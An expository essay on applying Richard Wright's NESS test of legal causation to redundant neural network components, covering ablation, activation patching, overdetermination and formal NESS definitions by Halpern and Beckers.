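# The NESS test of causation applied to redundant neural network components

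## Why single ablations find no cause when many components agree

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test as a test of causation for tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, something is a cause of an effect if it is a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the effect. Lawyers want a test like this for cases where several people each did enough to bring about a harm, or each contributed a small part to a total that was more than enough, so that the harm would still have happened if any one of them had not acted.

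For many of a neural network's outputs, dozens of internal parts push towards the same answer, so switching off any single part leaves the answer unchanged. It may be a mistake to conclude from this that the part did nothing. Understanding why, and how Wright's test might help, requires knowing roughly how a network produces an answer and how researchers experiment on it.

### How components add up to an answer

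A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. In the simplest way of running a model, it outputs the token with the highest logit.

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of neurons. Each neuron turns its inputs into a single number, its activation. Researchers also work with features, which are patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that tend to appear when the text contains something specific, such as a comma inside a list of numbers. "Component" can refer to any of these, as long as the analysis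 treats it as one variable.

The most important fact here is that each head and each MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses this fact to split a model's final logits into one contribution per component, with an error of at most 0.0001. The split is exact only after a rescaling step that depends on the whole total, but it does show how much each component contributed in a single run.

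Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how much each head contributes directly to the answer in a small task. They showed models a dozen sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and had them label a new one. In the model Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; a lead of 2 nats makes one label about seven times as probable as the other.) A lead of 1.3 nats for the right label therefore requires at least seven heads. About two dozen other heads push against whichever label came last, so some contributions are negative.

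### Taking a component out, and putting one back

A list of direct contributions leaves out the effects a component has through later components. To capture those effects, researchers use ablation. They replace a component's activation with a baseline value, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see what changes. The baseline can be zero, the component's average activation over many texts, or its activation on another input.

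Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component overwritten by its saved value, and checks whether "Rome" has become less likely relative to "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the swap changes the information about the landmark and keeps what the prompts share. Setting the activation to zero would remove everything the component carried.

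Patching can be done in two directions. In noising, the researcher spoils one component in a normal run to test whether it is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher starts from the spoiled run (the whole Louvre prompt) and restores one component to its Colosseum value to test whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, calls these two modes "necessity" and "sufficiency".

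Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose an output appears only if A and B are both active. Noising either one removes the output, while denoising either one alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose A or B is enough. Noising either one alone does nothing, because the other still produces the output, while denoising either one restores it. A researcher who ran only these noising experiments would conclude in the second case that neither A nor B mattered.

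### The but-for test and two fires

Noising one component at a time applies a very old test of causation, the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law: C is a cause of E only if E would not have happened but for C. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, summarizes the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is what a researcher does when ablating a network's components one per run.

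Ablating components one at a time shares an old difficulty with the but-for test. If a sailor drowns after someone destroyed the ship's life preserver, a court has to imagine the world without that act, and it isn't obvious what should take the act's place. A network researcher replaces the component's activation with a chosen baseline value, which gives a definite answer, but the answer still depends on that choice.

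Two people independently light fires that meet and burn down a house. Either fire would have burned it down alone, so removing just one would not have saved the house. Under the but-for test, then, neither fire was a cause. Courts uniformly reject this conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such a case is called overdetermination, meaning that more causes act at once than are needed to produce the effect.

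Preemption is a similar case, except that one cause produces the effect and so stops a backup from producing it. Suppose the first fire arrives at noon and burns the house down before the second arrives an hour later. The house would still have burned that day without the first fire, so the first fire again fails the but-for test. But here nobody thinks both fires destroyed the house. An adequate replacement for the but-for test must count both fires as causes when they meet, but only the first when the second arrives too late.

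*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that an intervention that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged does not show that the activations had no causal role, since the behaviour may have been overdetermined. Removing candidates one at a time cannot settle the question, because it gives the same result for a redundant cause as for a component that played no part. The paper considers the problem manageable because a model can be rerun as often as one likes. It compares this to using a time machine to prevent one of two fires, then going back to prevent the other, and concludes that if the house burned both times, the event was overdetermined. But the house would also burn both times if neither fire ever reached it and an arsonist burned it down. Only preventing both fires together would distinguish the two cases.

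### Nine votes where six would do

Each of the two fires is sufficient by itself, but in many cases no single factor is. The UK Supreme Court's *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) concerned businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic and held insurance against outbreaks of disease near their premises. The insurers argued that the cases near any one business made no difference, because the government would have imposed its national restrictions anyway. The court replied with examples from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. In one, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen could have done it. In another, a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. No single push or vote is necessary or sufficient, yet the court thought it absurd to say that no one's actions destroyed the bus. It treated all the Covid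 cases as equal causes of the restrictions.

The board meeting example applies directly to a network. Suppose nine components each cast one vote for a token, and the token needs six votes to become the output. Removing any one component leaves eight votes, so the output stays the same. The output changes only when four components are removed, which leaves five votes. Because the token has a margin of three votes, ablating the components one at a time finds no cause.

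Denoising doesn't help either. Start from a spoiled run in which none of the nine votes for the token, restore one of them, and the token has one vote out of the six it needs. So the advice to run both kinds of experiment, which works for Heimersheim and Nanda's two-part examples, fails here:

| What the output needs | Spoil one component in a normal run | Restore one component in a spoiled run |
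|---|---|---|
| Both of two components | Output disappears | No change |
| Either of two components | No change | Output returns |
| Any six of nine components | No change (eight votes left) | No change (one vote) |

Larger numbers of components make the problem worse. Suppose 300 components vote for a token that needs 200 votes. The token survives the loss of any 100 of them, but not of any 101. None of the 300 single ablations removes the token, and neither does any of the 44,850 ablations of pairs. Ablating any set of 101 voters would remove it, and there are more than 10^81 such sets, but this helps little if a researcher doesn't know which of the model's many thousands of components are voters.

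Whether a component passes the but-for test depends on how many others agree with it. If exactly six of the nine components had voted, each of the six would have been a but-for cause. When the other three vote too, none of the six is a but-for cause, even though each does just what it did before.

The example is idealised. Real contributions differ in size, some are negative, and components influence one another. The example also considers only whether the token wins, but removing a component lowers the count from nine to eight, which an exact score would show. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures in exploratory work for this reason. They warn that pass-or-fail measures can make significant contributors look unimportant, or can make one of many contributors look solely responsible because it happened to be the one that crossed the threshold.

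### Mueller's argument about missed causes

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) makes the fullest case that this is a problem for research practice. He starts from the premise that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, takes the counterfactual theory of causation for granted. On that theory, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, E depends on C if E would not have occurred without C. Researchers apply it by intervening on one component at a time, so they systematically miss redundant causes.

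Mueller illustrates this with two neurons that feed a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activation almost to its maximum, and when both are active the second adds very little. Ablating either one therefore has a tiny effect, and a researcher concludes that neither contributed. Mueller grants that simultaneous redundant causes are rare in ordinary life. The judges in the insurance case said similarly that, in the vast majority of cases, if Y would have happened without X, then X didn't cause Y. But a network layer contains many simultaneous causes, some of which are bound to have similar effects, and engineers can often prune a network heavily without losing much performance. Redundant causes could therefore be fairly common in networks.

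Mueller also discusses preemption. Some models contain backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job. He thinks a simple ablation would reveal the main head but not the backup, which shows up only once the main head is gone. This seems to slightly overstate what ablation can reveal. If the backup fully compensated for the loss, the output wouldn't change and the researcher would miss the main head as well.

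Mueller argues that missing a few causes matters even when there are many components to search, because networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others. The misses would then not be random, and whole classes of mechanism would stay hidden. He also argues that weak contributors can be missed even though effects in networks come in degrees and a weak contributor has a small effect rather than none. Researchers usually pick an effect size as a cutoff and discard whatever falls below it, which again sorts components into causes and non-causes. Each of the 300 voters, for example, supplies a third of one per cent of the total, so a cutoff at one per cent would exclude them all.

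His remedies are less convincing than his diagnosis. He acknowledges that testing every combination of components is infeasible, so he suggests greedy searches. He also suggests both ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it isn't. Injection can find a cause that would be sufficient alone, but in the nine-component vote it adds only one vote to a tally of zero. Perhaps a researcher could raise a single component's activation enough to outweigh six, but that would show what the component can do under abnormal conditions and very little about what it did in the original run.

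Mueller also acknowledged that, although preemption and redundancy in a general sense had been found in language models, "simultaneous overdetermination has not yet been attested in large language models". When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add, so each has a measurable effect. As of 2024, then, the argument identified something single ablations could miss without showing that it occurs in language models. Later evidence looks more like a vote, with many components contributing to the same output. Gao and Gao found that removing any single head among those that retrieve the label worsened performance by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together worsened it by 0.74. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found cases where either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could change the answer.

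Wright's test seems well suited to this problem because it requires only that a component be necessary within some set of actual conditions sufficient for the output, not that it be necessary given everything else that was happening. Does each of the nine voters, and each of the 300, then count as a cause, and what must we assume about the network to reach that conclusion?

The other question is whether Wright's choice of a sufficient set is too permissive, since finding a set in which one voter is necessary requires leaving out other voters that were in fact present. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also allow a departure from the facts in their definitions of causation. They test whether the effect depends on a candidate cause under a contingency, which is a setting of other variables that may differ from the actual one. Critics can fairly worry that with enough freedom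 to choose the setting, almost anything would count as a cause.

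## Wright's test and what "sufficient" means

The idea behind Wright's test goes back to John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. Mill argued that laws of nature usually connect an effect with a set of conditions, all of them needed to produce it, rather than with a single event. A match, for example, starts a fire only together with oxygen and something dry to burn. Mill also noticed that one kind of effect, such as death, can have several such sets. But Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation* that he assumed only one set would be complete on any given occasion. His account therefore did not cover cases where more than one set is complete, such as when two fires meet.

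The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré dropped that assumption in *Causation in the Law* (1959). On their view, a condition can be causally relevant on a particular occasion because it completes one sufficient set, even if other sets were complete too. Each of the two fires completes its own set, along with oxygen, fuel and a house. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, an article recommending Wright's test to the Scottish courts, describes Hart and Honoré's version as "largely identical" to his. But Wright (2001) writes in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that Hart and Honoré apparently assumed a cause must be either necessary for the effect or sufficient for it independently of any competing cause. That assumption would rule out one of twenty people pushing a bus as a cause of its moving, because that person's push is neither necessary nor independently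 sufficient.

Philosophers know the idea better from John Mackie, who introduced the INUS condition in 1965. The letters stand for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, borrow Mackie's example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit is insufficient because it would not have burned the house down without oxygen and flammable material nearby. It is non-redundant because the oxygen and the material would not have started a fire without it. Together they were sufficient for the fire but not necessary, since a dropped cigarette could also have burned the house down.

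This closely resembles Wright's test, but Mackie used it only to describe general laws. For a single occasion he kept the but-for test, and when two factors were each sufficient, he treated the pair as the cause and denied that either factor was a cause individually. By the same reasoning, the voters in the nine-component vote would be a cause as a group, but none of them would be a cause individually.

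In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Wright named the test and extended it to contributors that are neither necessary nor independently sufficient. He also removed several exceptions that Hart and Honoré had made to fit common sense, such as one for merely giving another person the opportunity to act. He distinguished senses of "necessary" and "sufficient" in a 1988 article, tightened the wording in the 2001 article, and answered critics and defined what he means by a causal law in a 2011 essay. Ingeborg Puppe, a German scholar of criminal law, had arrived at much the same criterion in 1980 without knowing Hart and Honoré's work.

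### The wording

In the 2001 version, a condition counts as having contributed to a consequence exactly when two things are true. The condition must be "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions", and that set must be enough to bring the consequence about.

A *condition* need not be an action or even an event. Wright describes a chain that can hold 200 pounds until Bob lets a link rust, after which it can hold only 150. Carol hangs 220 pounds on the chain and it breaks. It would have broken without the rust, because 220 pounds is too much even for a sound chain. It would also have broken without the extra 20 pounds, because 200 pounds is too much for the rusty one. Neither the rust nor the extra weight passes the but-for test, but each is necessary for the sufficiency of some set of conditions. The rust is necessary in a set with a 200-pound load, and the extra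 weight is necessary in a set with a chain of ordinary strength.

A sufficient set must also include absences, which makes the list of conditions very long. Fumerton and Kress give the example of a railway switchman who fails to pull a switch, causing two trains to collide. A truly sufficient set must include the fact that nobody, including Bill Gates, was watching over him and would have stepped in. They don't think this refutes the test, because courts have other ways of narrowing down who is liable.

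*Existing* means that every condition in the set must have been present on the occasion. The set may still omit facts, such as the second fire. Some critics think this amounts to pretending that the second fire never burned. Wright and Puppe disagree, because omitting the fire does not mean assuming it didn't burn. They add that one must still check that none of the omitted facts stopped the chosen set from being complete.

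The *antecedent* of a causal law is the "if" part of "if these conditions hold, then that follows". A condition in it doesn't have to end before the effect begins, since a fire needs oxygen for as long as it burns.

The phrase *necessary for the sufficiency* corrects Wright's earlier wording, which required a cause only to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress saw that irrelevant conditions could meet this requirement. If we add the pink ribbon in the fire-starter's hair to all the conditions that were sufficient for a fire, the enlarged set is still sufficient. The ribbon is trivially a necessary element of that set, because without the ribbon it would be a different set. But the ribbon isn't necessary for the set's *sufficiency*, because the other conditions are sufficient without it. Wright says he had always meant the test this way.

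The new wording doesn't solve a trickier example from Fumerton and Kress. Let N be a complete set of conditions for a fire in someone's basement, and suppose the owner is wearing a blue shirt. It is then true that either he is not wearing a blue shirt or N holds. This fact doesn't guarantee a fire, because it would also be true on any day when he wore white. But together with the fact that he is wearing blue, it implies N, and therefore the fire. The blue shirt is thus necessary for the sufficiency of a set with two members. Fumerton and Kress respond by excluding sets whose members have a sufficient condition hidden inside them. Formal versions of the test mostly avoid the problem, because their sets contain only statements that a variable has a particular value, and nobody would normally define a variable for "no blue shirt or N".

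### Twenty-six mills on a creek

Wright relies on *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, to go beyond Hart and Honoré. Twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek above the plaintiff's land. Each discharge was "merely nominal" and would have done no harm alone, but the combined stench made the land useless to its owner. The court wrote, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

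Suppose that it takes N discharges to cause the injury, where N is much greater than one but less than twenty-six. No single discharge is sufficient, and none is necessary, because the other twenty-five are at least N. But any mill's discharge, together with N − 1 of the others, forms a set that is sufficient and would not be sufficient without it. The 26 − N discharges outside the set don't change this, because they added to the stench and did not prevent the others from causing it.

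This case is like a vote in which N of twenty-six voters must agree. Wright and Puppe make the same argument about three votes for a proposal that needs two, and Fumerton and Kress mention five people who each put a drop of poison in someone's coffee when three drops are enough to kill. The nine components that vote for a token needing six votes are in the same position as the mills.

The court's words support Wright less clearly than he suggests. If no single defendant caused the injury but all of them together did, then perhaps only the group was a cause, as Mackie would say. Wright's test instead counts each mill as a cause.

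Wright then changes the example to have two polluters, one responsible for N discharges and the other for the rest. If N is fifteen, the first polluter's fifteen discharges are sufficient on their own, and the second polluter's eleven are neither sufficient nor necessary. Wright still counts the second polluter as a cause. He forms a set from the eleven discharges and only four of the first polluter's fifteen. This set has fifteen discharges in total, so the eleven are necessary for it to be sufficient. He denies that this is a trick, because the first polluter did make at least four discharges.

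Puppe rejects this step. Wright and Puppe explain that she would either put the first owner's whole contribution in the set or leave it out, and once it is in, the set is already sufficient without the second owner's. Wright thinks it cannot matter who supplied which units of sewage. He also suggests a simpler way to reach his verdict, which is to use necessity only to work out which conditions belong in the causal law, and then to count as a cause anything that helped satisfy one of those conditions, even if there was more than enough of it. Contributions in a network vary in size, so the dispute will matter whenever one large component could have replaced several small ones.

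### Weak necessity

Wright distinguishes three strengths of necessity. A condition is strictly necessary for an effect if the effect never occurs without it, as oxygen is for an ordinary fire. It is strongly necessary if the effect would not have occurred without it on this occasion, which is the but-for test. It is weakly necessary if some set of actual conditions that includes it was sufficient for the effect but would not have been without it. Wright's test requires only weak necessity. If just one sufficient set was present, weak and strong necessity coincide, which is why the but-for test works well in ordinary cases.

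A condition can be weakly necessary without being strongly necessary, as in a logical formula that Beckers (2020) uses as an illustration in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. The formula works like a lamp with two batteries and a switch. When the switch is on, the lamp draws on battery B, and when it is off, on battery A. In the example, both batteries are charged and the switch is on. The lamp would shine with the switch on or off, so having the switch on isn't strongly necessary. But having the switch on and battery B charged guarantees light, while a charged battery B alone does not, since the switch could have been off and battery A flat. Having the switch on is therefore weakly necessary, so it is a cause under Wright's test. Many people would hesitate to agree, and it would not be a cause under the counterfactual condition that Beckers later adds to the test.

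Stapleton proposed stating the test as a but-for test with several removals, and compared it to a series of experiments. One removes actual factors one after another until the remaining ones are only just enough to produce the effect, then removes the candidate. If the effect would now disappear, the candidate played a part. For the mills this gives Wright's answer, because once only N mills are left, removing any one of them prevents the injury.

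Wright objects that Stapleton's procedure cannot separate causes that reinforce each other from a cause and its unused backup. Suppose a fire burns a house down at noon, an hour before a second fire arrives. Removing only the first fire doesn't save the house, but removing both does. Stapleton's procedure therefore counts the second fire as a cause, even though the house had already burned down when it arrived. A researcher who ablates components in growing groups follows much the same procedure, so a positive result has the same ambiguity.

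American law has adopted part of Wright's thinking. Many American courts rely on the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute. In its third version (2010), section 26 keeps the but-for test and section 27 covers harms with several sufficient causes. The comments to section 27 explain these cases using sets of conditions, but Wright and Puppe object that the rule itself does not capture this. They read the rule as requiring a court to disregard the competing cause and then apply the but-for test. To decide which competing causes it may disregard, the court must already know whether they helped produce the harm or came too late.

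### Lawful and causal sufficiency

Fumerton and Kress distinguish five senses of "sufficient", two of which matter here. X is lawfully sufficient for Y if X and the laws of nature together logically imply Y. X is causally sufficient for Y if X also brings Y about.

Lawful sufficiency is easier to define, but it is too weak, because laws of nature also let us infer causes from their effects, and one effect from another effect of the same cause. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be that tall. A rapidly falling barometer may be a reliable sign of a storm without causing it.

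Fumerton and Kress use a case about a ship to show that this creates trouble for Wright. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and keeps a ship from reaching port on time. Further upriver, a second collapsed bridge would have stopped the ship if the first had not. Wright held that the second collapse was not a cause, because the ship never got that far. But the wreck of the second bridge blocked the channel, the ship was below it, and there was no other route. Given what ships can and can't do, these facts guarantee that the ship would not arrive. The second collapse is necessary for the sufficiency of that set, so the collapse passes Wright's test if "sufficient" means lawfully sufficient.

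Wright's explanation of what a cause is would rest on an unexplained notion of causing if he adopted the obvious solution and required causal sufficiency. Fumerton and Kress call this "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation".

Wright replied that he had always meant causal sufficiency and should have been more explicit. A set of conditions is causally sufficient only if every condition in the "if" part of a causal law actually held, and so did the "then" part. The law by which fires destroy houses includes the condition that the fire reaches the house while it is still standing. Of the two fires, only the noon fire met this condition. A law about wrecked bridges stopping ships would require the ship to reach the wreck. Causal laws also have a direction, which rules out the flagpole's shadow as a cause.

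In the 2011 essay, which Beckers quotes at length, Wright defined a causal law as a statement derived from experience. If all its conditions hold, the consequence follows immediately, whatever else is the case, and if any condition is missing, it does not follow. This definition deals with the second bridge, but it is still circular, because Wright explains the direction of these laws by saying that the "if" part *causes* the "then" part. Fumerton and Kress concede that an account that takes causal sufficiency for granted could still be valuable.

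The circularity is fairly harmless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network specifies which values depend directly on which others and the order of calculation. We can know these dependencies without working out what causation is or discovering the relevant laws by experience. Fumerton and Kress also object that the test presupposes determinism. They imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element happens to decay. No earlier conditions guaranteed the explosion, but whoever planted the bomb surely helped to cause it. This objection is also weaker for a network, because its input and weights determine its logits. Chance matters only if the effect is a token that the model draws at random.

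### Writing the laws as equations

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, finds Wright's test intuitive but objects that it doesn't define when a set of events is sufficient. In a case of poisoned tea, it is unclear whether the set must also include the victim's lack of immunity and the absence of an antidote, or where such additions would end. He concludes that the definition has to refer to an explicit model of the causal relations.

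Such a model consists of variables and structural equations. A structural equation is a rule that gives one variable's value as a function of the variables that directly affect it. Halpern's running example is a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let M be 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. Then

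F = max(L, M),

which is 1 if at least one of L and M is 1. The equals sign works as it does in a computer program: calculate the right-hand side and assign the result to F. The equation doesn't run backwards, so setting F to 1 by other means tells us nothing about lightning. Factors outside the model, such as the weather that produces lightning and the motives of the arsonist, together form the *context*, which determines L and M.

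To represent an intervention, we replace a variable's equation with a fixed value. If someone stops the arsonist, M becomes 0 and everything that depends on M is recalculated. Ablation does the same to a network, where the variable is the component's activation and the fixed value is the baseline. If each component is one variable, the input text can serve as the context.

According to Beckers, who corresponded with him, Wright is sceptical about using structural equations because he associates them with counterfactual theories like the but-for test. Beckers thinks this is a mistake. Pearl describes a structural equation as a law specifying what value a variable would take for every combination of values of the other variables. This is close to Wright's own idea of a causal law, including its direction from cause to effect, and one can use such equations without accepting any particular counterfactual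 definition of a cause.

### Halpern's version

Halpern first defines plain sufficiency. A set of events is sufficient for an effect if fixing the variables in the set at the stated values produces the effect in every context. A set is *strongly* sufficient if it also stays sufficient when we add any other facts that were true on the occasion. A candidate is then a cause if there is a set containing it for which four conditions hold:

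- **NT1.** Every event in the set actually happened.
- **NT2.** The set is strongly sufficient for the effect.
- **NT3.** The set without the candidate is not strongly sufficient.
- **NT4.** The candidate is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other three conditions.

Suppose that lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match, and the forest burns. To test whether the match is a cause, we use the set that contains only M = 1. The match did fall, so NT1 holds. With M fixed at 1 the forest burns in every context, and adding the fact that lightning struck doesn't change this, so NT2 holds. Removing M = 1 leaves an empty set, which does not guarantee a fire because the forest doesn't burn in a context with neither lightning nor match, so NT3 holds. NT4 holds because the candidate is a single event. The match is therefore a cause, and the same steps with L = 1 show that the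 lightning is also a cause.

Whether the match meets NT3 depends on the choice of set. If the set had contained both the match and the lightning, removing the match would have left the lightning, which is sufficient, and the match would have failed. The match passes because the test requires only one suitable set.

The late fire shows why Halpern needs strong sufficiency. Lighting the second fire is sufficient in the plain sense, because the house then burns in every context, from either the first fire or the second. But if the model has a variable for whether the second fire reached a standing house, we can add to the set the fact that it didn't. Then, in a context without the first fire, the second fire is lit but never reaches the house, and the house survives. So lighting the second fire isn't strongly sufficient, and no larger set of actual facts makes it a cause. This argument works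 only if the model has a variable that shows which fire did the damage.

Halpern points out a flaw in his own version. Suppose officials would cancel an election in bad weather, and the weather is part of the context. The weather is fine, people vote, and Mr. B wins. No set of votes guarantees his win in every context, because in some contexts there is no election, so under this version his victory has no cause. Halpern therefore proposes checking sufficiency only in a chosen collection of contexts. The test would need the same restriction when applied to a network, since otherwise a few components would have to force the same token on every possible input text.

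### Beckers's version

Beckers builds the definition the other way round: the context stays as it was, and the other variables in the model vary freely. In his version, a set of values is sufficient for an effect if the effect's own equation gives that effect for every possible combination of values of the variables outside the set. C = c is then a *direct NESS cause* of E = e if there is a collection of other values, called W, such that

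1. C = c and all the values in W are actual;
2. C = c and W together are sufficient for E = e;
3. W without C = c is not sufficient for E = e.

For the match in the forest, W can be empty. The match fell, so M is 1, and F = max(L, M) is 1 whether L is 0 or 1. The match is therefore sufficient by itself. The empty set isn't sufficient, because with nothing fixed, L and M could both be 0, which makes F 0. The match is therefore a direct NESS cause, and so is the lightning. If the fire had needed both, the equation would be F = min(L, M), and W would have to contain the lightning. The match would still be a cause, because the two together would be sufficient and the lightning alone would not.

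Although both versions make the match and the lightning causes, they differ in what may change while one tests a set:

| | Halpern's version | Beckers's direct version |
|---|---|---|
| The context | Takes every possible setting, or every setting in a chosen collection | Stays as it was |
| Other variables in the model | Follow their equations or keep their actual values | Take every possible value |
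| Causes that work through other variables | Can count | Count only through a chain of direct causes |

The last row follows because the other variables can take any value. Suppose lightning starts a fire and the fire produces smoke. Lightning isn't a direct NESS cause of the smoke, because if we hold the lightning fixed and let the fire variable vary, there may be no fire and no smoke. Beckers therefore also defines C as a NESS cause of E if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C to E.

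Beckers gives two reasons for rejecting Halpern's version. The milder reason is that Wright intended causation to carry over along chains, while Halpern told Beckers that he had not designed his definition to do so. The more serious reason is that Halpern's version can miss a plain but-for cause. Suppose a trainee assassin has orders to shoot, and a supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee loses his nerve, and the supervisor shoots the victim, who would have lived without her shot. In this model one of the two always shoots, so the victim dies in every context and even the empty set is strongly sufficient for the death. Removing the supervisor's shot from a set therefore can never make that set insufficient, and NT3 fails. The test was designed to find more causes than the but-for test, so it should also find every cause that the but-for test finds. This is a serious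 defect for networks, because a backup component that has taken over from a silent one is in the supervisor's position.

Baldwin and Neufeld gave the earliest version of the NESS test in structural equations in 2004, and Beckers objects that its results depend on how one writes an equation. Suppose E is on only if A and B are both on, and in fact all three are off. A being off is enough to keep E off, and so is B being off, so by Wright's test each is a cause. Under Baldwin and Neufeld's definition, neither is a cause if the equation is written "E is on when A and B are on", but both are causes if it is written "E is off when A is off or B is off", even though the two equations express the same function. Two programs that compute identical networks could then have different causes inside them. Beckers adds that their definition belongs to the same family as the Halpern–Pearl definitions,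 in which the effect must depend on the cause under some suitable intervention, and he proves that the NESS test has no such requirement.

The direct version also suits transformers, because every attention head and MLP block contributes directly to the residual stream, whatever else it does through later components. We can therefore ask whether a head's own contribution completes a sufficient set without first tracing all its indirect effects. The phrase "every possible value" is harder to apply to a network. In Beckers's models, each variable has a list of values it can take. If a component outside the set could take an arbitrarily large value against the output, hardly any set would be sufficient, so sufficiency in a network is always relative to a range of permitted values. From here on, "NESS cause" alone means a direct NESS cause in Beckers's sense, with such a range given.

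## Does the test make every weak contributor a cause?

The test is easiest to apply to one layer of a network, because the components in a layer don't affect one another. In this setup, everything outside the layer stays as it was in the actual run, and each component is either present or ablated. A component adds a fixed amount of support for the output, called its weight, when present and nothing when ablated. The output appears if the weights of the present components add up to at least a threshold, q. In the actual run, every component is present and the output appears. The setup also assumes that every weight is positive, because components that reduce support for the output complicate the sums.

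A set of components is then sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least q, because it must reach q even in the worst case, when every other component is absent. So a component is a NESS cause if some group of the other components has a total weight below q and adding the component brings that total to at least q.

### Equal votes

In the nine-component vote, each component has weight 1 and q is 6. Each of the nine is a NESS cause, like each mill on the creek, because it can complete a group of six with five of the others.

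The minimal sufficient sets are the groups of exactly six components, and there are 9!/(6! × 3!) = 84 of them. A given component is in 56 of these sets, because there are 8!/(5! × 3!) = 56 ways to pick the other five members from the remaining eight components. Each component is therefore in two thirds of the sets.

The same counting works for k equal components when the output needs q of them. The number of minimal sufficient sets is the number of ways to choose q components from k, which is C(k, q) = k!/(q! × (k − q)!). Each component is in C(k − 1, q − 1) of these sets, a fraction q/k. This fraction is never zero, so every component is a cause however large the margin is. Under the but-for test, the components are causes only if k equals q.

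Philosophers and computer scientists have used small cases of this kind. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, imagine three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, has Mr. B win an election by eleven votes to none, and notes that the Halpern–Pearl definition counts all eleven voters as causes. Wright's test gives the same verdict:

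| Example | Present (k) | Needed (q) | Minimal sufficient sets | Sets that include a given component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers lifting a trunk | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Nine-component vote | 9 | 6 | 84 | 56 |
| Election won 11–0 | 11 | 6 | 462 | 252 |
| 300 voters | 300 | 200 | about 4 × 10^81 | about 3 × 10^81 |

The number of minimal sufficient sets a contributor belongs to doesn't measure its importance. Braham and van Hees describe a committee that passes a proposal if member 1 votes for it, or if at least three of the other four members do. When all five vote in favour, member 1 belongs to only one minimal sufficient set, while each of the others belongs to three. It would be odd to conclude that member 1 contributed the least, since that member's vote alone is enough to pass the proposal.

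The weights don't need to be exactly equal, and in real components they never are. Matsui and Matsui prove in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* that unequal votes behave exactly like equal ones if, for some number r, the r lightest voters together reach the threshold and the r − 1 heaviest do not. Suppose nine components have weights between 0.95 and 1.05 and the threshold is 5.5. The six lightest total at least 5.7 and the five heaviest at most 5.25, so any six components are enough, no five are, and the counts of 84 and 56 still hold.

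### Unequal votes and the margin

When the weights differ more than this, it helps to think about what is left out of a sufficient set. Let T be the total weight of all the components, so that the margin is m = T − q. Suppose a component has weight w, and let F be the components left out of a sufficient set that includes it. Two things must hold if the component is to be a cause:

1. The set is sufficient with the component in it. Its weight is T − F's weight, which must be at least q, so F weighs at most m.
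2. The set is not sufficient without the component. T − F's weight − w must be below q, so F's weight plus w is more than m.

A component with weight w is therefore a NESS cause exactly when some set F of other components has a total weight of at most m, but adding w brings the total to more than m. In an experiment, the researcher can ablate F without losing the output, but loses it after ablating the component as well.

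This links sufficient sets to flipping sets. In the nine-component vote the margin is 3, so F can be any three of the other eight components, and adding the candidate to F gives a flipping set of four. There are 56 ways to choose F and 56 minimal sufficient sets that include the candidate, because leaving out three companions is the same choice as keeping five. In *Audita*, a proposed system for working out which agents caused an accident, Du and Chen (2026) prove this more generally for monotone models, in which adding a contributor never takes the effect away. In these models a contributor is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set.

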